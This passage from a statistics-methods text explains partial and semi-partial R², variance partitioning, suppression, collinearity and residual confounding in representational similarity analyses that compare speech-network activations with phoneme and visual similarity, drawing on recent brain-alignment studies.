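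Predicting phonemes from activations therefore gives the same answer as predicting activations from phonemes. *Linear Model and Extensions* includes the related result that, in a regression with one predictor, swapping the predictor and the outcome does not change the slope's test statistic. The textbook concludes that least squares gives no information about the direction of a relationship.

This symmetry holds when X is a single variable and the errors come from the same pairs used to fit the weights. If X consists of several measures, such as the activation similarities of four layers, the partial R² is still defined, but it is no longer the square of a single partial correlation.

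### Partial and semi-partial R²

Some studies divide the reduction in error by the total variation in Y, not by the error that Z leaves. The result is the semi-partial R², which is simply the difference between the two R² values:

$$R^2_{\text{semi-partial}} = R^2_{Y\sim X+Z}-R^2_{Y\sim Z} = 0.266-0.160 = 0.106.$$

Adding X to a regression of Y on Z increases R² by about 0.11, which is the square of 0.325, the correlation between Y and X after Z is removed from X alone. This increase depends on which variable is the outcome, and is 0.080 when Y is added to a regression of X on Z.

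Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) use the semi-partial form in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*. They predicted electrode recordings from the brains of nine people with epilepsy who listened to a podcast. Their predictors were the activations of speech networks and simpler descriptions of the speech, such as its phonemes. For each set of predictors, they calculated how much R² fell when they left that set out. This drop is the "unique" part in variance partitioning, which divides explained variance among several sets of predictors.

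The two measures can differ greatly when the confounder predicts the labels well. Suppose visual similarity alone reached an R² of 0.80 and adding activation similarity raised it to 0.90. The partial R² would be 0.50, because activation similarity removes half of the remaining error, while the semi-partial R² would be 0.10. A large partial R² can therefore correspond to a small share of the total variation in phoneme similarity, so a paper that reports it should also report how much the confounder explains alone.

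Within one study, the choice between partial and semi-partial R² often doesn't affect the conclusion. The error of the smaller regression depends only on Y and Z, so it is the same for every layer and for the untrained copy of the network. In the example, the semi-partial R² is always 0.84 times the partial R², so both measures rank the layers identically. They may rank collections of captions differently, because visual similarity may predict phoneme similarity better in one collection than in another.

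### When the control leaves nothing, or reverses the sign

The partial R² would be exactly zero if the raw correlation between activations and phonemes were 0.24 instead of 0.50, because the numerator of the partial correlation is $r_{XY}-r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}$ and $r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}=0.60\times0.40=0.24$. This product is the correlation X and Y would have if they were related only through their linear relationships with visual similarity.

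Adding activation similarity to a model that already includes visual similarity would leave the R² at 0.160, so it would explain nothing further. On its own, activation similarity would still have a correlation of 0.24 with linguistic similarity (an R² of about 0.06), which would look like a solid result over thousands of pairs.

The following values show what happens as the raw correlation changes while the other two correlations stay at 0.60 and 0.40:

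| Raw correlation $r_{XY}$ | R² with X and Z | Partial R² | Root of partial R² | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.266 | 0.126 | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| 0.24 | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.191 | −0.191 |
| −0.02 | 0.266 | 0.126 | 0.355 | −0.355 |

At 0.10, the raw correlation is positive but the partial correlation is negative. Among pairs with equally similar photographs, those with more similar captions would have less similar activity. *Linear Model and Extensions* treats such reversals as cases of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship changes direction when an analyst controls for another variable.

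The last row shows a more serious problem with reporting only partial R². The raw correlation is almost zero, and after controlling for visual similarity, the relationship is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Yet the partial R² is 0.126, the same as in the first row.

A coding mistake can have the same effect. If the analyst accidentally compares activation similarity with phoneme distance, every correlation involving Y changes sign. The analyst would notice the problem from the partial correlation, which becomes −0.355, but not from the partial R², which stays at 0.126.

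Controlling for visual similarity can also raise the correlation. Suppose visual similarity had no correlation with phoneme similarity, but still correlated at 0.60 with activation similarity. The partial correlation would then be $0.50/0.80 = 0.625$, up from 0.50. Visual similarity would not be a confounder, since it would affect only the activation similarities. It would add noise to them, which the regression would remove.

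For the picture-copying network, in which X equals Z for every pair, the partial correlation is undefined because the numerator and denominator of its formula are both zero. The error-based formula still works and gives zero, since adding a second copy of visual similarity leaves the error unchanged. A layer that copies the picture almost perfectly is harder to judge, because its X residuals are so tiny that small errors in computing the similarities can make up a large share of them.

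### The visual-similarity control in the 2020 study

Chrupała and colleagues applied this control to the mean-pooled activations of the visually grounded model. In the top recurrent layers, activation similarity still helped predict phoneme-string similarity after visual similarity was included in the regression. They call this contribution substantial and conclude that the correlation between activations and phoneme strings is not solely due to the pictures. They show the scores only in a plot and do not state the size of the contribution in the text.

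This is evidence against the picture-copying explanation in the layers where it was most plausible, but visual similarity may still have inflated the correlation. In the worked example, controlling for visual similarity reduces the correlation from 0.50 to 0.355, yet a researcher could truthfully report that activations predict phonemes beyond what the pictures explain.

A positive partial R² also does not show that the network learned the phonology, since the activations of an untrained copy can follow phoneme similarity too. Suppose the untrained copy of the example layer had a raw correlation of 0.20 with phoneme similarity, and a correlation of 0.08 with visual similarity that arose only because similar pictures have similar-sounding captions. Controlling for visual similarity in both copies would lower the untrained copy's correlation with phoneme similarity to 0.18 and shrink the gap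 between the trained and untrained copies from 0.30 to 0.17. Analysts should run the control on both copies because the smaller gap better estimates how much training increased the agreement with phonemes beyond what visual similarity explains.

### Why the plot shows a root of an absolute value

The plot shows $\sqrt{|R^2_{\text{partial}}|}$ rather than partial R² itself. Chrupała and colleagues do not explain why they take the absolute value and the square root, but both steps have a likely purpose.

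Taking the square root puts the score on the scale of a correlation, so readers can compare it with the Pearson's $r$ values in the paper's other plots. In the example, the fair comparison is between 0.50 and 0.355, or between their squares, 0.25 and 0.126. Comparing a raw correlation of 0.50 with a partial R² of 0.126 would greatly overstate how much of the agreement comes from the pictures.

The absolute value is probably there because a negative number has no real square root, and partial R² can be negative in some analyses.

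The plot cannot show whether the partial correlation is positive or negative, because squaring already removes that sign from partial R². The first and last rows of the table above would therefore appear at the same height. The absolute value also hides whether partial R² itself is negative, which would mean that adding activation similarity made the predictions worse.

A reversed relationship is unlikely for a layer with a strong raw correlation, because the raw correlation would have to be smaller than the product of the activations' and the phonemes' correlations with the pictures. Even if those were 0.80 and 0.40, the raw correlation would have to be below 0.32. Readers can check this if the paper reports all three correlations. The simplest remedy is to report the partial correlation with its sign, which is also the sign of X's weight in the larger regression.

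### Why partial R² can be negative on held-out pairs

Partial R² cannot be negative if the analyst fits the regressions and measures their errors on the same pairs. Giving X a weight of zero turns the larger regression into the smaller one. Least squares fitting minimizes error, so the larger regression's error cannot exceed the smaller one's.

This guarantee does not hold when the analyst fits the weights on some pairs and measures the errors on others. Suppose that, once visual similarity is in the regression, activation similarity has no relationship with phoneme similarity in the held-out pairs, but gets a weight of 0.10 by chance in the fitting pairs. In the units of the example, the smaller regression has an error of 840 per thousand held-out pairs. Adding activation similarity increases this error by $0.10^2\times640 = 6.4$, so the partial R² is $-6.4/840$, or about −0.008. The square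 root of its absolute value is 0.087. A plot of this root would show a small positive score for a predictor that made the predictions slightly worse.

Chrupała and colleagues held out half of their data when a method had parameters to train. Mean-pooled RSA has none, but the control adds regressions with weights to estimate. They do not specify whether they measured the regression errors on the fitted pairs or on held-out ones. Their use of the absolute value suggests that they thought negative values were possible, which would fit with held-out pairs.

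Shimizu and colleagues instead set any negative R² to zero, because a negative amount of variance has no meaningful interpretation. They computed R² by dividing the recordings into five consecutive chunks and testing on each chunk after fitting their models on the other four. Setting negative values to zero avoids presenting a failed prediction as a positive score, but it makes averages slightly too high, since chance errors above zero remain and those below it disappear. For example, if two layers had scores of 0.01 and −0.01, their average would be 0, but setting the negative score to zero would raise it to 0.005. Taking the square root of the absolute value would give both layers a score of 0.10.

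The square root makes such small values look larger, even on the fitted pairs. If X truly adds nothing, the partial R² still averages about $1/(n-2)$ by chance for $n$ independent pairs, assuming normally distributed errors. For 500 pairs, that is 0.002, and its square root is 0.045. On held-out pairs, the average would be about −0.002, which the absolute value and the root would also turn into 0.045.

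For a layer that contributes substantially, the choice between fitted and held-out pairs matters little, because the larger regression has only one more weight than the smaller one and a few thousand independent pairs are enough to estimate that weight precisely. The choice matters for layers with a partial R² near zero, where readers cannot tell a weak contribution from none from the plotted height alone. For those layers, researchers should report the partial R² with its sign and state which pairs they used to measure the errors.

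## Controlling for several confounders at once

Visual similarity is rarely the only alternative explanation for a correlation between activations and phonemes. Two captions may also produce similar activity because they are about equally long, because the same person read both, or because they share words. Some of the similarity would appear even in an untrained copy of the network. A researcher can control for all of these together by turning each into a list of pairwise similarities, in the same order as the lists for activations, phonemes and pictures:

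| Possible confounder | Similarity of two captions |
|---|---|
| Length | phonemes in the shorter caption divided by phonemes in the longer one |
| Speaker | 1 if the same person read both, otherwise 0 |
| Word overlap | of all the different words in the two captions, the share that occur in both |
| Network architecture | cosine of the pooled activations in the untrained copy |

Length matters because it limits how similar two phoneme strings can be. Turning a string of 10 phonemes into one of 20 takes at least 10 insertions, so Y for these two captions cannot exceed 0.5, which is also their length similarity in the table. If the pooled activations differ between short and long captions, X and Y will tend to correlate even if the layer contains nothing else about the phonemes.

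### Adding predictors to the regression

Multiple-regression RSA predicts label similarity from activation similarity and all the confounders together:

$$\hat{Y} = b_0 + b_X X + b_1 Z_1 + \dots + b_k Z_k.$$

The weight $b_X$ estimates how much phoneme similarity rises with activation similarity among pairs that have the same value on every confounder. Partial R² works as before, except that the smaller regression now contains all the confounders.

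Many studies treat brain or network activity as the outcome and the candidate explanations as predictors. This choice doesn't change the partial correlation if the confounders are the same.

Controlling for the confounders one at a time is not enough. Suppose a layer's activation similarity is an equal mixture of visual similarity and length similarity and nothing else. Suppose also that these two confounders are uncorrelated and each correlates at 0.40 with phoneme similarity. The layer's raw correlation with phoneme similarity would be 0.57. Controlling for either confounder alone would leave a partial correlation of 0.44. With both in the regression, activation similarity would explain no further variance in phoneme similarity.

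### Unique and shared variance

Variance partitioning divides the explained variation into a part that only the activations can supply, a part that only the pictures can supply, and a part that either could supply. For two predictors it takes three regressions:

$$R^2_{\text{unique}(X)} = R^2_{X+Z}-R^2_{Z}, \qquad R^2_{\text{unique}(Z)} = R^2_{X+Z}-R^2_{X},$$

$$R^2_{\text{shared}} = R^2_{X}+R^2_{Z}-R^2_{X+Z}.$$

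In the worked example, the correlations were 0.50 between activations and phonemes, 0.60 between activations and pictures, and 0.40 between phonemes and pictures. The R² values for predicting phonemes are therefore 0.250 from activations alone, 0.160 from pictures alone and 0.266 from both.

| Part | Calculation | Share of the variation in phoneme similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to activations | 0.266 − 0.160 | 0.106 |
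| Unique to vision | 0.266 − 0.250 | 0.016 |
| Shared | 0.250 + 0.160 − 0.266 | 0.144 |
| Unexplained | 1 − 0.266 | 0.734 |

More than half of what activation similarity explains on its own is shared with visual similarity. The three correlations do not justify treating this shared 0.144 as the size of the confounding, or counting it as phonology because the activations predict it.

Suppose one layer contains only a noisy copy of the picture. Its activation similarity correlates at 0.60 with visual similarity and, through the pictures, at 0.24 with phoneme similarity. The shared part of the variance in phoneme similarity is 0.058, and the activations have no unique part. Suppose another layer contains only a noisy copy of the phoneme string. Its activation similarity correlates at 0.50 with phoneme similarity and, through the phonemes, at 0.20 with visual similarity. The shared part is 0.066,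 almost the same as for the first layer, although the pictures had no influence on this one. Only the activations' unique part, which is 0 for the first layer and 0.184 for the second, distinguishes the two.

Counting only the variation that the activations uniquely explain also underestimates the phoneme-copying layer's contribution. The layer explains 0.250 of the variation, all of it due to phonology, but the analyst would report 0.184.

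With more predictors, the number of parts grows quickly. Three sets of predictors give seven parts, and five sets give 31, so analysts usually group the confounders and calculate only the parts they need. For example, the variance that A and B share with each other but not with C is

$$R^2_{A+C}+R^2_{B+C}-R^2_{C}-R^2_{A+B+C}.$$

Shimizu and colleagues used this calculation to test whether speech networks capture meaning that is relevant to the brain. They described each word's meaning by having GPT-4 answer 56 yes/no questions about it. They measured how much of the activity in a part of the frontal lobe these answers explained beyond what sound, phonemes and syntax explained. Adding a speech network's activations to the regression reduced that amount, so the network supplied some of the same information about meaning that the simpler features could not account for.

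### When the shared part is negative

The shared part is a difference between R² values, not a variance, so it can fall below zero. Suppose activation similarity correlates at 0.40 with phoneme similarity and at 0.50 with visual similarity, while visual similarity does not correlate with phoneme similarity at all. The R² for both predictors is

$$R^2_{X+Z} = \frac{0.40^2+0^2-0}{1-0.50^2} = 0.213.$$

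The shared part is then $0.160+0-0.213=-0.053$. Visual similarity explains nothing alone, yet adding it raises R² from 0.160 to 0.213.

Statisticians call this suppression, because the regression uses visual similarity to remove noise from activation similarity. With all variables measured in standard deviations from their means, the fitted equation is $\hat{Y}=0.53X-0.27Z$. For example, two pairs of captions might both have activations one standard deviation more similar than average. In one pair, the photographs are two standard deviations more similar than average, which fully accounts for the similar activations, so the equation predicts average phoneme similarity. In the other pair, the photographs have average similarity, so the equation predicts phoneme similarity 0.53 standard deviations above average. A regression on activation similarity alone would predict 0.40 for both pairs.

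Speaker similarity probably acts as a suppressor in the Flickr8K data. A reader's voice is likely to affect the activations, but the phoneme string depends on a text that someone else wrote. Whether the same person read two captions is therefore almost unrelated to whether they have similar phoneme strings, unless some readers happened to receive captions with similar wording. Adding speaker similarity should then raise the estimate for phonology, if it has any effect.

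Suppression does not require a confounder that is completely unrelated to the labels. When all three correlations are positive, the shared part is negative whenever

$$r_{XZ} > \frac{2\,r_{XY}\,r_{YZ}}{r_{XY}^2+r_{YZ}^2}.$$

In the worked example, this threshold is 0.98, far above the actual correlation of 0.60. If pictures correlated with phonemes at only 0.10, the threshold would fall to 0.38, and a correlation of 0.60 would make the shared part negative. Overlap and suppression can partly cancel each other, so a shared part near zero does not prove that two predictors are unrelated.

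### Highly correlated predictors

The more closely the predictors follow each other, the fewer pairs there are that can tell them apart. Suppose activation and visual similarity correlate at 0.95, and activation similarity correlates at 0.50 with phoneme similarity. The results then depend heavily on the remaining correlation:

| Phonemes with pictures | R² with both | Weight of activations | Weight of vision | Unique to activations |
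|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.256 | 0.74 | −0.26 | 0.054 |
| 0.50 | 0.256 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.006 |

A different sample of captions could easily change one correlation by 0.05, which would reduce the unique part by almost nine-tenths and leave the overall fit the same. Collinearity, the overlap between predictors, therefore harms estimates of each predictor's contribution far more than it harms prediction.

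The usual measure of collinearity is the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2_j)$, where $R^2_j$ comes from predicting predictor $j$ from all the others. It is the factor by which collinearity increases the variance of that predictor's estimated weight. The factor is 1.6 for two predictors that correlate at 0.60, and 10.3 for two that correlate at 0.95.

In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, Kolling and Toneva (2026) used brain scans of seven people listening to stories. Their predictors were 65 properties of each word's meaning, such as whether it relates to a face, a landmark or speech. These properties overlapped heavily. The median variance inflation factor was 5.3, so the other 64 properties predicted about 81% of the variation in a typical property.

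Kolling and Toneva removed one property at a time and measured the drop in the variance that the properties shared with a language model. The largest drop was about 3%. A small drop doesn't show that a property is unimportant, because related properties supply most of the same information when it is missing. Removing the 20 highest-ranked properties together reduced the shared variance by 27%, although their individual drops added up to only 17%. Removing a whole group of related confounders is therefore a better test of whether the group matters than removing them one at a time.

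### Whole feature sets as predictors

In RSA, each confounder is a single column, and ordinary least squares is usually enough for a few columns and thousands of pairs. When the predictors are the features themselves, such as the 2,048 image features of a photograph, there are so many columns that ordinary least squares can fit noise. Ridge regression limits this by penalizing large weights, and the analyst chooses the strength of the penalty by testing on data that the regression has not seen.

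A single penalty suits some feature sets better than others. In the study by Shimizu and colleagues, the phonemes took up 39 columns and a speech network's activations between 1,024 and 1,280, before a step that reduced the larger sets. A penalty strong enough to control the network's columns might shrink the phoneme weights too much. Banded ridge regression gives each feature set its own penalty:

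$$\min_{\beta_1,\dots,\beta_m}\ \Big\|\,y-\sum_{i=1}^{m}F_i\beta_i\Big\|^2+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i\,\|\beta_i\|^2,$$

where $y$ is the outcome, $F_i$ holds the columns of feature set $i$, $\beta_i$ holds their weights and $\alpha_i$ sets the strength of their penalty. With one feature set, this is ordinary ridge regression.

The choice of penalty affects variance partitioning because every part depends on the R² of the joint model. Suppose an unsuitable penalty lowered the joint R² in the worked example from 0.266 to 0.246. Both unique parts would fall by 0.02, making the part unique to vision slightly negative. The shared part would rise by 0.02, so the two feature sets would seem to overlap more than they do.

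This may matter for Kolling and Toneva's main result. Their language model, LLaMA2-7B, explained 0.039 of the variance in brain activity, and the 65 properties explained 0.028. The joint model also explained 0.039, which left only 0.0007 unique to the properties. They describe choosing one penalty for each location in the brain rather than one for each feature set, so they may have underestimated the variance unique to the properties, which are the much smaller set. Banded ridge would address that problem, but it can't resolve collinearity. If two feature sets contain the same information, we can't tell which of them produced the outcome, whatever penalty we use.

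### Using another network as the control

A second network can serve as a control when the features that matter are hard to list. In *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) used language-only models as the control. They wanted to know whether models trained on both images and text match the brain because of what they learned from images or because of the language model inside them.

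Bavaresco and colleagues used brain scans of 16 people who thought about the meanings of 180 words, which form 16,110 pairs. For words that participants had read in sentences, the researchers used the language-only model's distances between words to predict those of its vision-language counterpart. They then correlated the residuals with the distances in brain activity. If the language component had produced the vision-language model's match with the brain, this correlation should be clearly lower than the one computed with the model's original distances.

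In the brain's language network, the correlation fell significantly for only one model, IDEFICS2. In the visual network, it fell for both IDEFICS2 and LLaVA-NeXT, which build on large language models and generate text. It did not fall significantly for VisualBERT, an older model that processes words and image regions together. Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that VisualBERT's match with the brain comes from its training on images. (Their text also lists a fourth model, LXMERT, which a footnote excludes.)

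They removed the language-only distances only from the model's side, not the brain's, so the result is technically a semi-partial correlation. This makes almost no difference here, because the original correlations with the brain were at most about 0.10. A more serious limitation is that a real drop can be too small to reach significance, particularly when the original correlation is so low. The test therefore gives better evidence that the language component matters in IDEFICS2 than that it doesn't matter in VisualBERT.

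For words that participants had seen with pictures, Bavaresco and colleagues changed the models' input instead of using regression, giving them only the word. The match with the brain dropped sharply for VisualBERT and LLaVA-NeXT but barely changed for IDEFICS2. Much of the original agreement in the first two models had therefore depended on receiving the same pictures as the participants.

The control network can also be an untrained copy of the model. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) scanned 102 adults on the first of seven days of learning an artificial language. They also trained small transformers with the same architecture, one to predict the next word, one to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and one to do both. They then predicted the dissimilarities between activity patterns at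 each location in the brain from the dissimilarities in the trained models and three nuisance matrices, for the untrained model, the length of each phrase or sentence, and the block of the experiment in which it occurred.

The analysis had to control for length and block because both varied with grammatical structure. Participants always heard noun phrases first, then simple subject–verb phrases, then full sentences, and the recordings lasted 2.4, 6.3 and 7.6 seconds respectively. Two full sentences could therefore produce similar brain activity because they had the same grammar, lasted equally long, or came at about the same point in the session.

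With these controls, the prediction model explained the most unique variance, even though the participants were judging grammaticality. However, unique variance depends on which other models are in the regression. In the second layer, the similarities of the combined model correlated at 0.54 with those of the judgement model and at only 0.27 with those of the prediction model, so including the combined model probably reduced the judgement model's unique variance more than the prediction model's. But the prediction model also did better when the researchers retrained each model from ten random starting points. All ten prediction models matched brain activity significantly, compared with four of the ten judgement models.

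### Controls with few observations

Researchers can use the same regressions when each observation is a whole language, but they then have far fewer observations. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied how the language model Qwen3-32B represents its role as an assistant. For each of 31 languages, they took the model's average activations when it answered as an assistant and subtracted its average activations when it played other characters, which gave a direction in activation space.

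The cosine between the English direction and the direction in each of the other 30 languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. It was higher for languages with a larger share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. But languages with more web pages may also have vocabularies closer to English, which could explain the pattern instead.

Lexical distance from English predicted the cosine on its own. When Yoo and colleagues put lexical distance and web share in one regression, web share was significant (p < 0.001, standardised weight 0.697) but lexical distance no longer was (p = 0.176). They conclude that similarity to English vocabulary does not explain the link with web share. The regression supports this, but it does not show that vocabulary has no effect. With at most 30 observations, a modest effect could fail to reach significance, especially if the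 two predictors are correlated.

The result was less clear-cut for tokenization, the way a model splits text into pieces. Qwen3-32B splits languages that are rare on the web into more pieces per character, and averaging over many small pieces could itself make the directions less similar. In a regression with web share and pieces per character, both remained significant predictors of the cosine, with weights of 0.485 and −0.429 respectively.

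Yoo and colleagues report these as separate regressions, each with web share and one competing predictor. A predictor can improve a regression that includes either control alone and still add nothing when both are included, as the mixture of visual and length similarity showed. A single regression with web share, lexical distance and tokenization would be a stronger test, although 30 languages may be too few to separate three overlapping predictors.

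### How far simple controls reduce brain scores

Such controls have changed how researchers interpret language models' ability to predict brain activity. According to Shimizu and colleagues, Hadidi and colleagues found that simple features such as word rate and position could account for most of the brain variance explained by GPT2-XL, an older language model. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, adds that the results of Hadidi and colleagues also depended strongly on whether they shuffled the data before dividing it into training and test sets. Shuffling puts test moments right next to training moments, and because brain activity changes gradually, a regression can score well by exploiting the similarity between them.

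Jia tested eight language models against stricter controls, including random features with the same number of dimensions, random features that changed as gradually as the real ones, and each model's own features shifted in time. Jia compared each model's score with that of the best-performing control. Across two datasets of recordings from inside the brain, only 67 of 432 combinations of model, dataset, layer and score met the criterion for a real advantage.

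Word meanings alone can account for much of the match between language models and brain activity. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of people listening to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Representations that use sentence context explained some unique variance, but they did not consistently outperform static word vectors, which represent a word the same way wherever it occurs.

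Shimizu and colleagues found a similar overlap for speech networks. Known features of the sound, phonemes, syntax and meaning could account for over 95% of the brain variance that the earliest layers explained, and over 75% of what the latest layers explained. The middle and later layers could in turn account for about 95% of the brain variance that phonemes explained. This overlap is a reason to doubt that speech networks predict the brain through some unknown property. It does not show that the networks failed to learn the known features, since we would expect the same overlap if they had learned phonemes well.

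## When the control removes too little or too much

A regression removes a confounder's influence only to the extent that the analyst has measured the confounder. If the image features measure the similarity of two photographs poorly, some of the pictures' influence stays in the partial correlation and looks like an effect of phonology, which is called residual confounding. The control can also remove some of the effect the analyst wanted to find if the measure of visual similarity contains information about language.

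### Noise in the confounder

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, demonstrate residual confounding with simulated data. On hot days people buy more ice cream and more people swim, so ice cream sales correlate with deaths in swimming pools. Over 120 simulated days, the correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. But when they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot the day felt, the partial correlation was still 0.33. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a spurious relationship 92% of the time.

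The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning that 40% of their variance came from the temperature and the rest was noise. Westfall and Yarkoni consider this typical of a single questionnaire item. They also calculated how often a standard significance test would find a relationship that the confounder fully explains. The rate should be 5%:

| Sample size | Confounder's correlation with each variable | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
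|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The error rate is highest in the largest samples, even though the correlations there are the weakest. The noisy control leaves a small correlation, which is easier to distinguish from zero in a larger sample. This is a particular problem for RSA, where a few hundred captions give tens of thousands of pairs.

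To see the effect on similarities, take the earlier case in which visual similarity correlates at 0.60 with activation similarity and at 0.40 with phoneme similarity, and fully explains the correlation of 0.24 between them. If the image features measure visual similarity with a reliability of 0.5, random error multiplies both of its correlations by $\sqrt{0.5}$, which lowers them to 0.424 and 0.283. The partial correlation is then

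$$\frac{0.24-0.424\times0.283}{\sqrt{(1-0.18)(1-0.08)}} = 0.138.$$

With 500 independent pairs, this gives a $t$ of about 3.1, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the layer encodes phonology beyond what the pictures explain.

"Noise" here means the gap between the cosine of two image vectors and the visual similarity that matters, since the cosine itself does not vary between computations. The gap arises partly because the cosine treats all 2,048 image features alike, whereas the model's image branch passes them through a linear layer that can learn to emphasise some and ignore others. Two photographs may therefore be more alike for training purposes than their cosine indicates.

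### Curved relationships and missing content

Even with a perfect measure of visual similarity, some confounding remains if the regression has the wrong shape. Suppose captions share words only when their photographs show the same kind of scene, which only the most visually similar tenth of pairs do. Phoneme similarity would then be flat over most of the range of visual similarity and jump near the top. If activation similarity jumps at the same point, a straight line fits neither well.

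If visual similarities are spread evenly over their range, a straight line explains only 27% of the variance of such a jump. If the jump has the same correlations as before, 0.60 with activation similarity and 0.40 with phoneme similarity, the control lowers the correlation between activation and phoneme similarity only from 0.24 to 0.19, even though visual similarity still explains all of it.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) checked the straight-line assumption in image networks. It compared networks with each other, treating the similarity of the input images as the confounder. Before any control, two networks with large random changes to their weights scored 0.99 out of 1 for similarity in their first layer, while a trained network and a version of it adapted to new images scored 0.95. Regressing out input similarity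 lowered the scores to 0.43 and 0.72, so the trained network and its adapted version now scored higher, as expected.

Cui and colleagues then added squared and higher powers of input similarity to the regression. The fit hardly changed, apart from a slight improvement in the deeper layers, so they kept the straight line. But they tested only how activations in an image network vary with the similarity of its inputs. The relationship between photographs and the wording of their captions may be much less regular, so anyone studying speech networks should repeat the check for both phoneme and activation similarity.

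Image features can also miss details that speakers often mention in captions. Image-recognition networks usually learn to name the main object in a photograph, so their features may contain little information about how many children are playing or whether a dog is running or jumping.

Even perfect visual features would leave a related problem, because they describe the whole photograph, while the speech network receives only the caption. Suppose one photograph shows a dog and a child on a beach, and two people describe it as "a dog runs" and "a child plays". The captions share a photograph, so their visual similarity is 1. A layer that represented only the scene each caption describes, and none of its sounds, would still produce different activations for the two captions, and their phoneme strings differ too. Over many such pairs, activation similarity would follow phoneme similarity even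 with visual similarity held constant. A network that represents the scene in the caption is therefore harder to rule out than the picture-copying network from earlier, which reproduces the actual photograph.

### Shared words

Captions that share words also share phonemes, and their activations may be similar because the layer encodes the words. A layer that no longer represents how words sound could therefore still give a positive partial R² after controlling for visual similarity.

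Suppose a layer gives each word an arbitrary code, unrelated to its pronunciation, and represents a caption as the sum of its words' codes. If the codes are all at right angles to each other and equally long, "a dog runs" and "a dog jumps" have a cosine of 0.67, because they share two of three words. "A dog runs" and "a child swims" share only "a" and have a cosine of 0.33. The phoneme similarities of these pairs were 0.56 and 0.2, so the layer ranks the pairs in the same order as phoneme similarity does, even though it encodes no phonemes.

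Controlling for visual similarity does little to remove a correlation produced by word overlap. Suppose word overlap correlates at 0.70 with activation similarity, 0.80 with phoneme similarity and 0.40 with visual similarity, and that these three similarities correlate with one another only through word overlap. Activation similarity and phoneme similarity then correlate at 0.56. Controlling for visual similarity lowers this correlation only to 0.52, a partial R² of 0.27.

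*Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) reports that in models of written text, sentence pairs with more words in common had higher cosine similarity in both English and Portuguese. The effect was somewhat weaker in models that adjust each word's representation to its context, but word overlap still seemed to be the main influence on similarity.

Speech networks also represent more than sound. Chrupała and colleagues (2017) tested an earlier visually grounded model on 34 pairs of words that sound the same but differ in meaning, such as "sale" and "sail". A classifier trained on the model's activations for whole captions could often identify which of the two words a caption contained, and it was generally more accurate with activations from higher layers. Since the two words sound the same, the classifier must have relied on the rest of the caption.

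The same study trained a classifier to decide whether a caption contained a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the classifier was right at best 65% of the time on Flickr8K and 79% on a larger collection of synthetic speech. This shows that the activations carry information about words, but a classifier could succeed by matching either sounds or word identities.

An analyst can add word overlap to the regression, but this changes what the regression tests. Among pairs with the same overlap, phoneme similarity varies mainly because the remaining words sound more or less alike, or because the shared words come in a different order. The regression then tests, for example, whether the layer represents "a dog runs" as closer to "a log runs" than to "a cat runs". This is a reasonable test for sound below the level of the word. But controlling for overlap also removes much of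 the variation in phoneme similarity, so a weak result would not show that the layer ignores the sounds of whole words.

In 2020, Chrupała and colleagues controlled only for visual similarity. Their positive result is evidence that the top layers preserve information about the wording of captions that the similarity of the photographs doesn't explain, but it doesn't show whether that information is about phonemes or words.

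### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether to control for a variable depends on how it is causally related to the other two. In the diagrams below, an arrow means "affects":

| Role of Z | Diagram | What controlling for Z does |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | X ← Z → Y | removes agreement that Z produces |
| Mediator | Y → Z → X | removes an effect of Y on X that passes through Z |
| Collider | X → Z ← Y | creates a relationship between X and Y, or distorts one |

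In the running case, the speech branch receives only audio at test time, so the photograph can affect the activations only through the caption:

$$\text{photograph}\rightarrow\text{wording}\rightarrow\text{sounds}\rightarrow\text{activations}.$$

Training adds detail to the last arrow. The network may use the sounds to recognise words, and the words to work out what the photograph shows:

$$\text{sounds}\rightarrow\text{words}\rightarrow\text{described scene}\rightarrow\text{activations}.$$

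The scene is therefore a confounder or a mediator, depending on the question. It is one reason people choose similar words, so it confounds a test of whether the layer stores phoneme strings. But it is also one way the sounds affect the activations, so it is a mediator when the question is whether the sounds matter to the layer at all. Controlling for visual similarity suits the first question, but for the second it removes part of the effect being measured.

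The data can't show whether visual similarity is a mediator or a confounder, because a pure mediator and a pure confounder with the same correlations both give a partial correlation of zero.

Controlling for a collider, a variable affected by both of the variables being compared, is more dangerous because it can create a correlation between unrelated variables. Suppose activation similarity and phoneme similarity are unrelated, but both affect a third variable that correlates at 0.60 with each. Controlling for this variable gives a partial correlation of −0.56 and a partial R² of 0.32. An analyst might make this mistake by controlling for how accurately the network retrieves photographs, which depends on both the activations and the captions. Restricting the analysis to captions that the network matched correctly carries the same risk.

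Visual similarity can't be a collider here, because the photographs and their features existed before the captions and activations. But Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) warn in *Making sense of sensitivity* that adding control variables indiscriminately can create or increase bias.

### Image features that contain language

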